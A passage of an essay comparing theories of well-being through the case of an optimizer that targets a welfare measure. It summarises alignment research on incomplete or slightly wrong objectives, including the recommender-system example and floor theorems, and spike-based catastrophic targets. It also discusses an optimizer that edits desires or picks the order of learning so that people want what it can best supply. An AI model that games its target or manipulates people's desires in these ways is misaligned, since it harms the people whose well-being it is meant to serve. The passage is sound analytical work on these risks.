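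The same distinction helps with Parfit's drug. If the addict really wanted each injection for its own sake, and knew he was getting it, Heathwood would have to say that he was pleased, although Parfit stipulates that the injections are not pleasant. But the cravings might be mere dispositions, which don't add to well-being on either theory. The distinction doesn't help with Ruth's case, since an optimizer could make her genuinely attracted to the lamp.

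On Heathwood's view, the hedonist and the desire theorist agree about all of Ruth's lives. The lamp life is wonderful for her because she wants the lamp lit and believes that it is. The tank life is also wonderful for her, as long as she wants what she seems to be getting. The life of joyless achievement is bad for her because being bored involves wanting to do something else. Both theorists therefore say that two lives most people find appalling are excellent, and the objective-list theorist disagrees with them.

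Many desire theorists would insist that the wanted thing must really happen. Heathwood says they can keep this requirement and add it to hedonism too, so that pleasure in something real is worth more than pleasure in an illusion. The two theories still merge, but the merged theory favors real life over the tank. The dispute between hedonism and desire theory then becomes one about whether truth matters, which Heathwood suspects may have divided the two camps all along. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* proposes that a satisfied desire benefits a person only while she is aware of its satisfaction. That rules out the tank and the unknown recovery of Parfit's stranger. None of these requirements rules out the lamp, because it is really on and Ruth can see it.

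A hedonist who thinks pleasure is a distinctive feeling can also reject the whole argument. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, most philosophers of well-being instead explain pleasure in terms of attitudes, but the distinctive-feeling view still has defenders.

Heathwood replies that these strange lives contain a great deal of welfare and very little else. The example in his 2005 paper is a man whose strongest desires are for an endless life of degrading pleasures. Heathwood says the man is well off, but he achieves nothing and his life lacks dignity, and a desire theorist can consistently add, "I would not wish this life upon anyone". This may well be a good defense of a theory of well-being, but it doesn't help anyone choosing a welfare target, because hitting the target perfectly could produce lives that the theory's own defenders wouldn't wish on anyone.

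### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

Parfit ends with a theory that would reject the tank, the lamp and the joyless masterpieces. He thinks hedonists wrongly assume that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Joyless knowledge and pleasure in worthless things may each have little or no value, while knowledge that someone enjoys or strongly wants has great value. Other hybrid theories include Robert Adams's, in which well-being consists in enjoying the excellent, and Richard Kraut's, in which it consists in loving things worth loving.

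Hybrid theories have problems even in ordinary life. *Taking Pleasure in the Good and Well-Being* raises the case of harmless pleasures that have no connection with any objective good. If Ruth enjoys popping bubble wrap, it seems odd to deny that it does her any good. Hooker rejects the requirement to combine the elements and thinks they can benefit people separately.

With an optimizer, the main difficulty is how to weigh enjoyment against worth. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, distinguishes theories that require both a subjective and an objective element from theories in which each element amplifies the value of the other. Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, considers how a person's level of well-being might depend on the amount of pleasure, the value of the thing enjoyed and how fully the person has it. Such theories allow many different formulas. The table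 below applies four of them to three invented lives, with enjoyment $E$ and worth $V$ both out of 100.

| Formula | Cheerful trifler ($E=90$, $V=20$) | Balanced life ($E=50$, $V=50$) | Weary genius ($E=20$, $V=95$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of $E$ and $V$ | 20 | **50** | 20 |
| $E \times V / 100$ | 18 | **25** | 19 |
| $E \times (1 + V/100)$ | **108** | 75 | 39 |
| $V \times (1 + E/100)$ | 38 | 75 | **114** |

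All four formulas combine enjoyment with worth, but three different lives come out best, depending on the formula. The product is no longer a safe compromise if an optimizer can raise enjoyment far beyond 100. A life with 10,000 units of enjoyment and a worth of 1 scores 100, four times as much as the balanced life, even though it is nearly the same as life in the tank. Taking the lower of the two numbers prevents this, but it also implies that making the weary genius twice as brilliant would not make her better off.

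Someone also has to decide what $V$ is for each thing a person might enjoy. In describing how a desire theorist could adopt a hybrid view, Heathwood suggests giving every state of affairs a number for how worthy of desire it is, with negative numbers for base objects. Hooker would give beauty and moral goodness different numbers than Parfit would, so the disagreement between their lists carries over into the hybrid theory. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *Hybrid Goods*, examine the grass counter and friendship as cases where part of the value comes from the person's attitudes and part from the thing itself. They connect such goods with the difficulty of choosing between good options that have no common measure. If Ruth's friendships and her novel have no common measure, no single set of numbers is the right one to give the optimizer.

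## Whether the goods separate or compete for the same resources

An optimizer for pleasure has no reason to ruin Ruth's novel unless the novel interferes with her pleasure, although the table of her possible lives was based on the assumption that every optimizer sacrifices whatever its target leaves out. If an implant could give Ruth as much pleasure as her brain can hold while she went on teaching and writing, pleasure and achievement would separate, the case earlier called indifference. If the implant worked only while she lay still, they would conflict, because each extra hour of pleasure would take an hour from her work.

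Either result is possible in the heavy-tailed models, which give no reason to expect one over the other. Scarcity is a reason to expect conflict, because goods that use the same hours, money or brain capacity cannot all grow forever.

### The Pareto frontier

An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier when no good in it can increase without another decreasing. Ruth's present life is far from the frontier. A cure for her insomnia would make her happier and probably improve her writing, so a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist would all favor it. Once she reaches the frontier, no such improvements remain, and any change that one theorist welcomes reduces a good that another may care about.

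*Constructing Goodhart*, a blog post, explains the same point with the old story of a Soviet nail factory judged by the number of nails it made. Buying more machines raises the count without changing the nails, so it does no harm. The shape of the mould affects both the number and the size of the nails. A smaller mould improves both if the current one casts giant, useless nails, but if the current mould is already sensible, a smaller one makes more nails of worse quality.

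The post argues that most real systems are already on the frontier, because everyone agrees to improvements that have no downside and only the contentious ones are left. That seems truer of factories than of people's lives, as Ruth's insomnia suggests. But a powerful optimizer would quickly use up the improvements without downsides, and could then increase what it is optimizing for only by taking from something else.

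This also shows how a positive correlation between two goods could turn negative. Suppose that people differ mainly in how much health, money and free time they have, and that each of them splits these fairly evenly between enjoyment and work. People with more resources then have more pleasure and more achievement, so the two correlate positively. If an optimizer gives everybody the maximum, lives differ only in how people split their resources, and more of one good always means less of the other. Guzey found no general trade-off between joy and meaning once he added enough lives to his chart, as we should expect if those lives lie well inside the frontier.

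### A target that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models what happens when a machine optimizes an incomplete list of the things people value. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute people care about. A function $U$ scores how good each state is, and a second function, $C$, measures the resources it requires. Both rise whenever any attribute rises, and only states with $C \le 0$ are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine receives a target that depends on only some of the attributes and changes the world step by step until the target is as high as it can go.

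Their example is a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four scores can sum to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the target.

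The table shows one possible course of events from an invented starting point. Scores cannot go below zero, because the sum of squares makes sense as a measure of resources used only for scores of zero or more.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community well-being | Target | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Spare attention used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
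| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimization | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest target | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimizing the incomplete target also raises total utility, so the designers would have no reason to doubt it. Then the target keeps rising while total utility falls. The fall is steepest at the end, where raising the target from 14 to 14.1 lowers total utility by nearly 2 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their own run, and total utility ended below its starting value for every pair of attributes they tried as the target.

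Their Theorem 1 covers the last row. It states that if the process settles at some state, every attribute outside the target is at its floor there. Suppose diversity were still above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed attention to increase revenue. That would raise the target, so the process could not have settled.

A floor of zero limits the damage in this example, but Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Suppose the floors are ignored and the state keeps moving away from the present one in a single direction, giving up more and more of some attributes to gain more of others. The condition is that, whatever the direction, this eventually leads to states that are either impossible or below any given level of utility. If the condition holds, then for every incomplete target, the machine will push utility below any given level, however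 low, provided that some attribute outside the target can fall far enough. If it fails, there is some incomplete target for which this result does not hold.

Diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition, given some technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility gained by giving it a little more of the resource. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, then past some point, moving resources from a neglected attribute to a favored one does more harm than good, and the harm grows without limit.

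They also consider two remedies. The first is to have the machine leave everything outside the target exactly as it was, so that any gain in the target would be a real gain. That is hard to arrange when nobody can list everything it must leave alone. The second is to update the target as the world changes. In the fourth row of the table, a unit of attention produces seven times as much diversity as ad revenue, so the designers should switch the target to diversity and community well-being. As long as the machine doesn't waste resources, targeting the attributes that are currently most sensitive guarantees some improvement for a small distance, after which the designers must choose again.

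Combining the two remedies works even better. If the designers always target the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the machine holds the rest fixed, the process ends at the best possible state, which here is 5 for each. Updating works only if people can react faster than the machine changes the world and the machine lets them change its target.

### Pleasure against achievement

The recommender's frontier is rounded, because each extra unit of an attribute costs more than the last. One of the comments under *Constructing Goodhart* reduces this shape to two goods, and it fits pleasure $P$ and achievement $A$ well. If

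$$P^2 + A^2 \le 100,$$

an optimizer for pleasure chooses $P = 10$ and $A = 0$. Lowering pleasure by 1 percent, to 9.9, would allow an achievement of about 1.4, since $9.9^2$ is about 98 and the remaining 2 units can go to achievement. The last sliver of pleasure is expensive and the first achievements are cheap.

On a straight frontier, $P + A \le 10$, each unit of achievement requires giving up one unit of pleasure, so giving up 1 percent of the maximum pleasure adds only 0.1 units of achievement. The frontier can also curve inward, as in the last column of the table, which uses $\sqrt{P} + \sqrt{A} \le \sqrt{10}$.

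| Pleasure | Achievement, rounded frontier | Achievement, straight frontier | Achievement, inward-curving frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.9 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 7.1 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 0.25 |

An inward curve would fit goods that demand specialization. If a novelist who writes half-time produces far less than half as much good work, mixing pleasure and work gives poor results on both. The curve would also fit a euphoria that destroys concentration even in small doses, since raising pleasure from 0 to 0.1 on the inward-curving frontier lowers achievement from 10 to 8.1.

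The shape of the frontier therefore determines how much pursuing one theory's good takes away from another's. On the rounded frontier, a hedonist who accepted 90 percent of the pleasure he wanted could leave someone who cares only about achievement with 44 percent of what she wanted, which makes sharing resources between theories attractive. On the inward-curving frontier, the same concession would give her almost no achievement. A strict maximizer of pleasure would refuse even the 1 percent sacrifice on the rounded frontier, because achievement doesn't count toward its target.

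A third theorist counts pleasure and achievement equally and adds them up. On the rounded frontier, her best life has about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. The hedonist's favorite totals 10, which is 29 percent less. On the straight frontier, every possible mix totals 10, so she considers a life of pure pleasure as good as any other. If she gave pleasure slightly more weight than achievement, pure pleasure would be the best choice there. *When Goodharting is optimal* similarly argues that some extreme behavior by AI systems looks like a clear failure but is in fact optimal. Whether it is optimal depends on whether returns are constant or diminishing. The post suggests that people dislike such results because they implicitly know something about the goal that nobody managed to write down.

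We don't know which shape the frontier of human lives has today. Even if we did, it would be poor evidence about the frontier a powerful optimizer would face, because people today can't change how much pleasure an hour of work gives them.

### When goods help one another

Several assumptions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are doubtful for well-being, including that every good uses up resources. Pleasure need not take any time of its own, since a cheerful person may enjoy her work as much as her holidays. Ruth's walk with her sister gives her pleasure and friendship in the same hour. If achievement used no resources that could go to pleasure, an optimizer for pleasure would gain nothing by removing achievement, and the argument for Theorem 1 would fail.

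Pleasure is more likely to separate from the other goods if it has a ceiling. If Ruth's brain can hold only so much pleasure, and an implant reaches that limit using a small part of her day, the remaining hours are free for other goods. But if the target is total pleasure, and the optimizer can enlarge her brain or build new ones, it can always use more matter and energy. The parts of her brain that store her knowledge of chemistry then compete with tissue that could produce pleasure.

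The model also assumes that the goods do not produce one another. In fact people work better at things they enjoy, and success is enjoyable. To see the effect, suppose that Ruth gets pleasure from two sources, a euphoric drug that gives an amount $E$, and her achievements, each unit of which gives half a unit of pleasure:

$$P = E + \tfrac{1}{2}A, \qquad E^2 + A^2 \le 100.$$

The most pleasant life now has $E$ at about 8.9 and $A$ at about 4.5, for a pleasure of 11.2. Although achievement isn't part of its target, the optimizer keeps nearly half of the greatest possible achievement because some success is an efficient way to please her.

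This protection lasts only while success remains a competitive source of pleasure. If a better drug makes euphoria ten times as easy to produce, so that the limit becomes $(E/10)^2 + A^2 \le 100$, the most pleasant life has $E$ at about 100 and $A$ at about 0.5. Similarly, an optimizer creating a perfect novelist would keep her cheerful if gloom made her stop writing, unless it found a way to make her write without cheerfulness. The links between the goods therefore make conflict less likely under moderate optimization, but an optimizer that can supply each good directly has little reason to preserve those links.

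### How low can the neglected goods fall?

A loss can be unlimited only if something outside the target can fall arbitrarily low. In Heathwood's simple desire theory, every frustrated desire subtracts from well-being, so a person with enough strong frustrated desires can be arbitrarily badly off. Pain might also have no natural limit. But a person can't have fewer than zero friends, and knowledge and achievement plausibly stop at zero too. An optimizer for pleasure could deprive Ruth of all three, which would be a terrible but limited loss on most objective list theories.

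Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, builds an objection on this point. In his example there are two goods, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below zero. Value is their sum, and the limit on resources is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has about 3.3 of each, totaling 6.6. An optimizer for happiness alone ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and no beauty. This is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), which totals 6, but slightly better than one of (2, 2), which totals 4, even though the optimizer destroyed all the beauty. Theorem 2's condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimization leaves people worse off than before. It shows only that the harm would be great if the floors were low.

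Neth also argues that the condition excludes too much. It can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get, because then every possible state, including those with endlessly falling attributes, is better than that limit. Yet happiness and beauty conflict in the same way when he puts their sum through a function that keeps total value between 0 and 1. The best state doesn't change, and the optimizer for happiness still ends in a corner.

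He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best possible state, at least one good outside the target is above its floor. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that optimizing the target cannot give the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if some good outside the target is now above its floor and every possible state that puts that good at its floor is worse than the present one. It implies that optimizing eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimized.

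Both ideas favor a well-rounded world. Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the goods to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, where a reasonable settlement would leave something for those without a representative. The comparison is weaker for goods within one life, because nobody is treated unfairly if Ruth has no achievements.

Actual Balance is also hard to maintain under powerful optimization if the goods simply add up. Suppose, on the rounded frontier, that a present life has 8 units of pleasure and 5 of achievement, which total 13. The most pleasant life totals only 10, so Actual Balance holds. But if technology raises the greatest possible pleasure from 10 to 100, the most pleasant life totals 100, far more than any life available before. An objective-list theorist who adds up the goods would then have to welcome that life, just as she would have to welcome a joyless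 life with enough achievement. So her verdict on the most pleasant life depends on how she combines the goods as well as on which goods are on her list.

None of these results shows how soon the harm would begin. Neth notes that they concern the long run, and that any conclusion about speed requires further assumptions about the path of optimization.

He is also doubtful about updating the target, which requires someone to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters. People use an incomplete target because they can't do that. He suggests a more modest approach, which is to optimize until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better target. That requires only a sense of whether life is improving, though effects can be slow to appear and other events can cause a decline.

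Well-being raises a further difficulty because the hedonist and the desire theorist disagree about which direction is an improvement. As Ruth becomes more euphoric and loses interest in her novel, nothing goes wrong according to hedonism. By contrast, the designers in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model agree about $U$ and only struggle to write it down.

### Targets that agree almost everywhere

A target can also do harm without leaving any good out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers researchers who check that a machine's values are close to human values and then let it optimize without limit. The paper calls the machine's values catastrophic if, whichever method of optimization the machine uses, the outcome's expected value to humans falls to the lowest possible level as the machine's power grows. It calls them partially catastrophic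 if the outcome ends up at or below some chosen level short of the best. It then examines three tests of closeness.

In the simplest case, the world has a finite number of states, and the machine's values may differ from people's on at most a certain fraction of them. If no state is perfect by human standards, values that differ on a single state can meet this limit and still be catastrophic. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four settings. People score them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. The machine agrees about the first three but scores the crash 1, so it chooses the crash.

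If some states are perfect, the machine must also misjudge all of them, since otherwise it might choose one. With 9 perfect states out of 1,000, it would have to misjudge at least 10. This holds if people give the states at least three different scores. By the same result, a hedonist and a desire theorist could give identical scores to 999,999 lives out of a million and still have no guarantee about the life that the optimizer picks.

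The second test is for a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms. It checks that the machine's scores rarely differ from human scores by more than a chosen tolerance. However strict the test is, some catastrophic set of values passes it. The proof adds a very thin spike to human values at the worst state, so that this state gets the top score. Making the spike thinner reduces the chance that a random check will land on it, but a strong enough optimizer will still find it.

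The earlier bound still holds despite this result because it allows no spikes. If two theorists' scores never differ by more than 5 points, each loses at most 10 points by getting the other's favorite. It is hard to know that there are no spikes, though, because a survey of ordinary lives can confirm that two theories nearly always agree but can't rule out a strange life about which they disagree completely.

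In the third test, Cross and colleagues borrow the attributes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell but include all of them in the machine's target, so that only the rates at which it trades one for another may be wrong. The machine then always ends up on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. But every point on the frontier is the best outcome under some target that increases with every attribute. A partially catastrophic target therefore exists exactly when people would rate some point on the frontier that badly. In their restaurant example, the target includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and some such targets would lead the machine to serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

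This test comes closest to a dispute between two objective-list theorists who agree about the list. On the rounded frontier, a theorist who counts pleasure and achievement equally could at worst end up with a total of 10 instead of 14.1, and only if the other theorist's weights were very one-sided. If the other theorist weighted pleasure at 60 percent and achievement at 40 percent, his favorite life would have 8.3 of pleasure and 5.5 of achievement, a loss of 2 percent by the first theorist's standard. That supports Grace's view that slightly wrong weights do little harm. The very worst outcome is possible only if, for some point on the frontier, no possible state has less of one good and no more of any other. Such frontiers exist, but Cross and colleagues call them unnatural, and it is hard to imagine one for human lives, because it is nearly always possible to have less of something.

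All three results prove that harmful targets can exist, but not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues say this explicitly, and they expect the most natural targets that pass a strict test to be good. Estimating the probability of a harmful target would require specifying how likely training is to produce each possible target. One idea is to treat simpler targets as more likely, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the targets, and the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes.

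The dispute about well-being is unusual in that we already have examples of the rival targets. The tank is a life that a hedonist scores extremely highly and a desire theorist would consider terrible. Ruth's lamp is the corresponding example for a desire theorist who counts her desires as she has them. It remains uncertain whether an optimizer could really produce those lives, and how much of everything else it would sacrifice to do so.

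*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which a sufficiently capable maximizer causes a catastrophe unless the description of its target contains an astronomical amount of information. "Maximize pleasure" contains very little, although a hedonist will say that it leaves nothing out. The paper also proves that for any amount of information, however small, there is a target whose pursuit improves on the present state of affairs if the machine's capabilities are limited enough. Maximizing the recommender's incomplete target likewise raised the total from 17 to 20 before it did any harm.

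## Whether fully informed desires would match a list of objective goods

An optimizer could aim to give each person whatever she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly. If everyone would want pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement under those conditions, this target would cover everything on a typical objective list without naming any of it. Desire theory and objective-list theory would then agree again about which lives are best.

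### Desires that rest on mistakes

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives examples of desires that, like the allergic woman's wish for cherry pie, would end once the person learned the facts. Someone wants to see a certain man hanged, then learns that the man is the defense attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who would like to become a lifeguard loses interest when he hears that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In both cases, information seems to have improved the person's attitude.

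Information can also create desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines that he has no wish to try pineapple but would love it if he did. A theory that counted only actual desires would imply that eating it couldn't benefit him.

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed two of the best-known versions of the idea. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt tests a desire by asking whether it would survive vivid and repeated exposure to all the relevant facts. Someone who has feared dogs since a childhood bite might lose the fear after fully taking in how rarely dogs bite. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Railton asks what a fully informed version of you would want you, as you actually are, to want. That can differ from what the informed version would want for itself, because the two of you have different needs. A fully informed Ruth would have no use for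 a chemistry textbook, but she could still want the real Ruth to read one.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. Philosophers call this informed self an Ideal Advisor.

Lonnie's case is easy because he already wants to feel better and is only wrong about how to do it. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), points out that theorists also expect idealization to settle conflicts among a person's ultimate aims, and to remove aims she would disown if she knew where they came from, such as a passion for a cause that is really a wish to impress a friend. Whether idealized desires would match an objective list depends mostly on these harder tasks, because the goods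 on the list are supposed to be ultimate aims.

### The argument for reconvergence

The argument that the two theories come back together has four steps:

1. What is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and thinking clearly.
2. People who really knew what pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement are like would want them for their own sake, and would prefer lives that contain them to lives that don't.
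3. Those are the goods on a typical objective list.
4. So the two theories favor the same lives.

The second step is a long-standing claim about human psychology. John Stuart Mill proposed that if people who know two things well prefer one of them, leaving moral reasons aside, that one contributes more to well-being. He expected such judges to choose the pleasures of the intellect over those of the body. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave a reason to expect this. His Aristotelian Principle holds that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. For example, someone who can play both chess and checkers will usually prefer chess. If Rawls is right, people who came to know more activities and developed more abilities would want knowledge and difficult achievements more than they do now.

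Current evidence is weak but consistent with fully informed desires matching a list of objective goods. Eudaimonia and desire fulfilment correlated at 0.66 in Margolis and colleagues' data, but the participants rated desires they already had, and nobody can survey fully informed people.

The argument would also fail if informed people wanted one thing far more than the rest. If everyone who had tried perfect bliss wanted nothing else, desire theory would agree with hedonism again, rather than with the objective list. Weights matter too, because two people can want the same four goods and disagree about how much friendship a masterpiece is worth. But on the rounded frontier, where giving up a little of one good yields a lot of another, optimizing with weights of 60 and 40 loses only 2 percent of the value, as judged by a theorist who prefers equal weights, so a rough match in weights might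 be good enough.

### Agreement about lives without agreement about reasons

Even if the second step is true and the two theories rank every life in the same order, they still disagree about why friendship is good for Ruth. As Sobel explains, a desire theorist holds that the right sort of desire makes something good for a person, and does not merely indicate that it is. A list theorist can say that informed people want friendship because they have noticed that it is good. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) discusses a view of this kind held by James Griffin, who thought that only valuable things are reasonable to desire.

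If fully informed desires matched the list, both theories would have an optimizer pursue the same lives, but only while those desires stayed the same. If a drug made every informed person indifferent to friendship, the list theorist would say that people no longer valued something good and were worse off without it, while the desire theorist would say that friendship had stopped being good for them.

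The two theorists also explain their original agreement differently. The list theorist thinks informed people agree because they notice what is objectively good, while the desire theorist thinks they agree because human beings happen to be built alike. A powerful optimizer could change that similarity.

### Whether one person can take in all her possible lives

People often assume they could choose well if they knew what each of their possible lives would be like. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes this ideal as a bird's-eye view that includes the perspective a person would have in each life, and she doubts that anyone could occupy it.

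Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, uses a choice between licorice and peach ice cream to explain the problem. Choosing licorice over peach doesn't change your tastes, so one person can judge both. But someone deciding whether to spend her life caring about other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them is also deciding what sort of person to be. To appreciate either life fully, she would already have to be the sort of person who lives it. An Advisor who could appreciate both would have to change her personality to suit each, and might have none of her own with which to prefer one.

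Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that this Advisor is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also suggests asking only what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. This is more realistic, but it weakens the reconvergence argument. A woman with no empathy may be incapable of knowing what close friendship is like, so her informed desires may not include friendship, though the list theorist will still say that she is missing something.

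Sobel and Loeb raise a related problem, that some experiences rule each other out. In Sobel's example, an Advisor comparing all of your possible first kisses would have to experience each one as a first kiss, but she could do that only once. One reply is that she could live through each possibility with no memory of the others, then recover all the memories at the end. She would then have the information, but she would be comparing the kisses as someone who remembers thousands of them, and no single kiss may seem very important to her.

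Murphy (1999) quotes an earlier paper in which Sobel argues that the limits that idealization removes help shape how we value things. Ruth may treasure her sister partly because she has only one sister and perhaps forty years left.

A more modest answer is that useful comparisons don't need complete information. People often choose sensibly between careers without living through both. According to Sobel, the philosopher David Lewis required only that the idealized person be able to imagine the options accurately, not that she know every truth about them. This standard seems sufficient for lives like our own, but it helps less with a state of bliss that no human has experienced, because nobody knows how accurately we can imagine it.

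### Which presentation of the facts counts

David Velleman raised a different problem in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). Brandt wanted people to take in the facts in an ideally vivid way, but the same facts can move us differently depending on how we represent them. Ruth could learn what another ten years on her novel would involve from a chart of her working hours, a film of her worst evenings, or the paragraph she would write about it in old age. All three could be accurate, yet she might want to continue after reading the paragraph and give up after watching the film. If no presentation is the right one, there may be no single answer to what she would want if fully informed.

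Showing her every presentation wouldn't solve the problem, because something would still have to determine how much each one influenced her. A better reply uses an idea that Sobel takes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote of a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to get the thing desired. On this view, the right presentation is the one that best conveys what the option would really be like, so the film would be misleading if the bad evenings were rare.

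A forecast of Ruth's experiences would not be enough to inform her fully, though, because her life in the tank and the same life outside it feel identical. She must also know that the sister in the tank isn't real, which again raises the question of how vividly to present that fact when she will never feel the difference.

### Why Ruth should care what her Advisor wants

Rosati also argues that even if an Advisor could exist, she might have no authority over the person she advises. Norlin's summary gives the example of a woman who points out her friends' faults too freely. Her Advisor needs empathy to understand the discomfort this causes them. But if the woman lacks empathy, the Advisor's wishes may not matter to her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary version of himself craves chocolate.

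Beaulieu's thesis on this argument, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, bases its reply on personal ideals. Rosati thinks that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations and so cannot deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu argues that a person's ideals are part of those motivations. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, the Advisor's empathy serves an aim she already has. If she has no such ideal, the reply doesn't help.

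The Advisor's desires get stranger as she gets better informed. Carlsmith imagines an informed version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that flow through tiny mirrored machines. He thinks the patterns probably aren't conscious, and he can't explain their appeal beyond saying that it is a bit like happiness and that abstract jazz may be a helpful comparison. He says that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Carlsmith asks whether there is any fact about who is right, given that he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process.

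The two theories reconverge only if the Advisor still wants recognizably human things. Mill's judges and chess players know only somewhat more than their neighbors, so they are weak evidence of what galaxy Joe would want.

### Why idealize at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that desire theorists have no good reason to appeal to informed desires. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and the battery helps the watch track it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and the battery would be pointless. Desire theorists think that desires determine what is good for us, as the reading would determine the time in that case, so they have no similar reason to improve the desires by informing them.

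Enoch suspects that theorists idealize desires because actual desires give implausible results, and that they adjust the theory until it gives better ones. That would undermine the reconvergence argument, because if philosophers chose their definition of "informed" because it leads to desires for friendship and knowledge, the match with an objective list would be expected and would not support the argument.

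Sobel replies that there is an independent reason to idealize. Someone who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, not as it would be. Informed desires are more truly desires for their objects, so a theory based on desires has reason to favor them. He compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between flavors so that she gets an accurate impression of each, and they can do this without knowing which one she will prefer.

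He also doubts that the theory was rigged to produce particular answers. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want, and someone rigging a theory would be unlikely to choose one whose answers are so hard to find out.

Enoch's reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again objects that these theorists rarely count all our actual responses and instead privilege some of them. Sobel's reason seems sound for cases like the marriage, where a false belief sustains the desire. It gives less support to the further requirement that people resolve their conflicts or drop aims they dislike, since a desire can be based on accurate beliefs about its object and still conflict with another desire.

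### Informed people with trivial aims

The strongest counterexample is Rawls's grass-counting mathematician, who has no false beliefs about grass and knows what she is giving up. Carlsmith thinks we can plausibly imagine perfectly coherent agents who want to eat bricks or to maximize suffering, and that anyone who bases value on idealized attitudes will have to accept some such cases.

A defender of reconvergence can say that such people are very rare. The Aristotelian Principle describes a tendency, so it allows exceptions. This is a fair defense if the claim is only that the two theories agree about nearly everybody, but they still disagree about almost all of the mathematician's life.

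Another defense would add a condition to the definition of informed desires that excludes pointless aims, so that counting grass would no longer add to the mathematician's well-being. But this is what Enoch complained about, because the only reason to add the condition is that a list theorist has already judged counting grass to be worthless.

### Editing desires and changing the order of learning

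An optimizer could make such people common. It could also replace Ruth's wish to write with a desire for a lit lamp, as described earlier. Before the change, idealization protects her, because a fully informed Ruth would want the optimizer to leave her alone. Afterward it no longer helps, because the new Ruth has no false beliefs about the lamp, and a vivid forecast of friendship and literature might not move her at all. If the theory always idealizes from her present motives, it will imply that the lit lamp is good for her the day after the change. Always starting from her earlier motives would bring back the problem that she could never outgrow them.

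Information can sometimes have much the same effect as editing. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her regards the book as brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will regard it as insightful. He also describes a bliss-inducing machine that rewards its users' brains so strongly that they regularly come to think of time in it as the highest good. It isn't clear whether full information includes reading the book or using the machine.

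The order in which someone learns the facts could also affect what they want. Suppose Ruth's Advisor must learn what both the machine and a close friendship are like. If she starts with the machine, she may find friendship dull and come to want only bliss. If she starts with friendship, she may see the machine as a threat to something she loves. She could end up knowing the same facts either way, but with desires that match hedonism in the first case and an objective list in the second.

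One way to exclude bad influences would be to ignore any that would have worked regardless of their content, such as a speaker who could convince people of anything. But this would also exclude the attachment people form to whatever town they grow up in, which few would call brainwashing. It also wouldn't exclude the novel, which works because of what it says.

A cautious theorist could count only the desires that Ruth would have whichever reasonable order she learned the facts in. These would probably include desires for health and freedom from pain. But the theory would give no answer where different orders lead to different desires, as they easily could for the choice between bliss and friendship. If the designers of a welfare target don't specify the order, the optimizer can choose it, and it will score best by choosing the order that leads to the desires it can satisfy most fully.

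### Would reflection lead different people to the same values?

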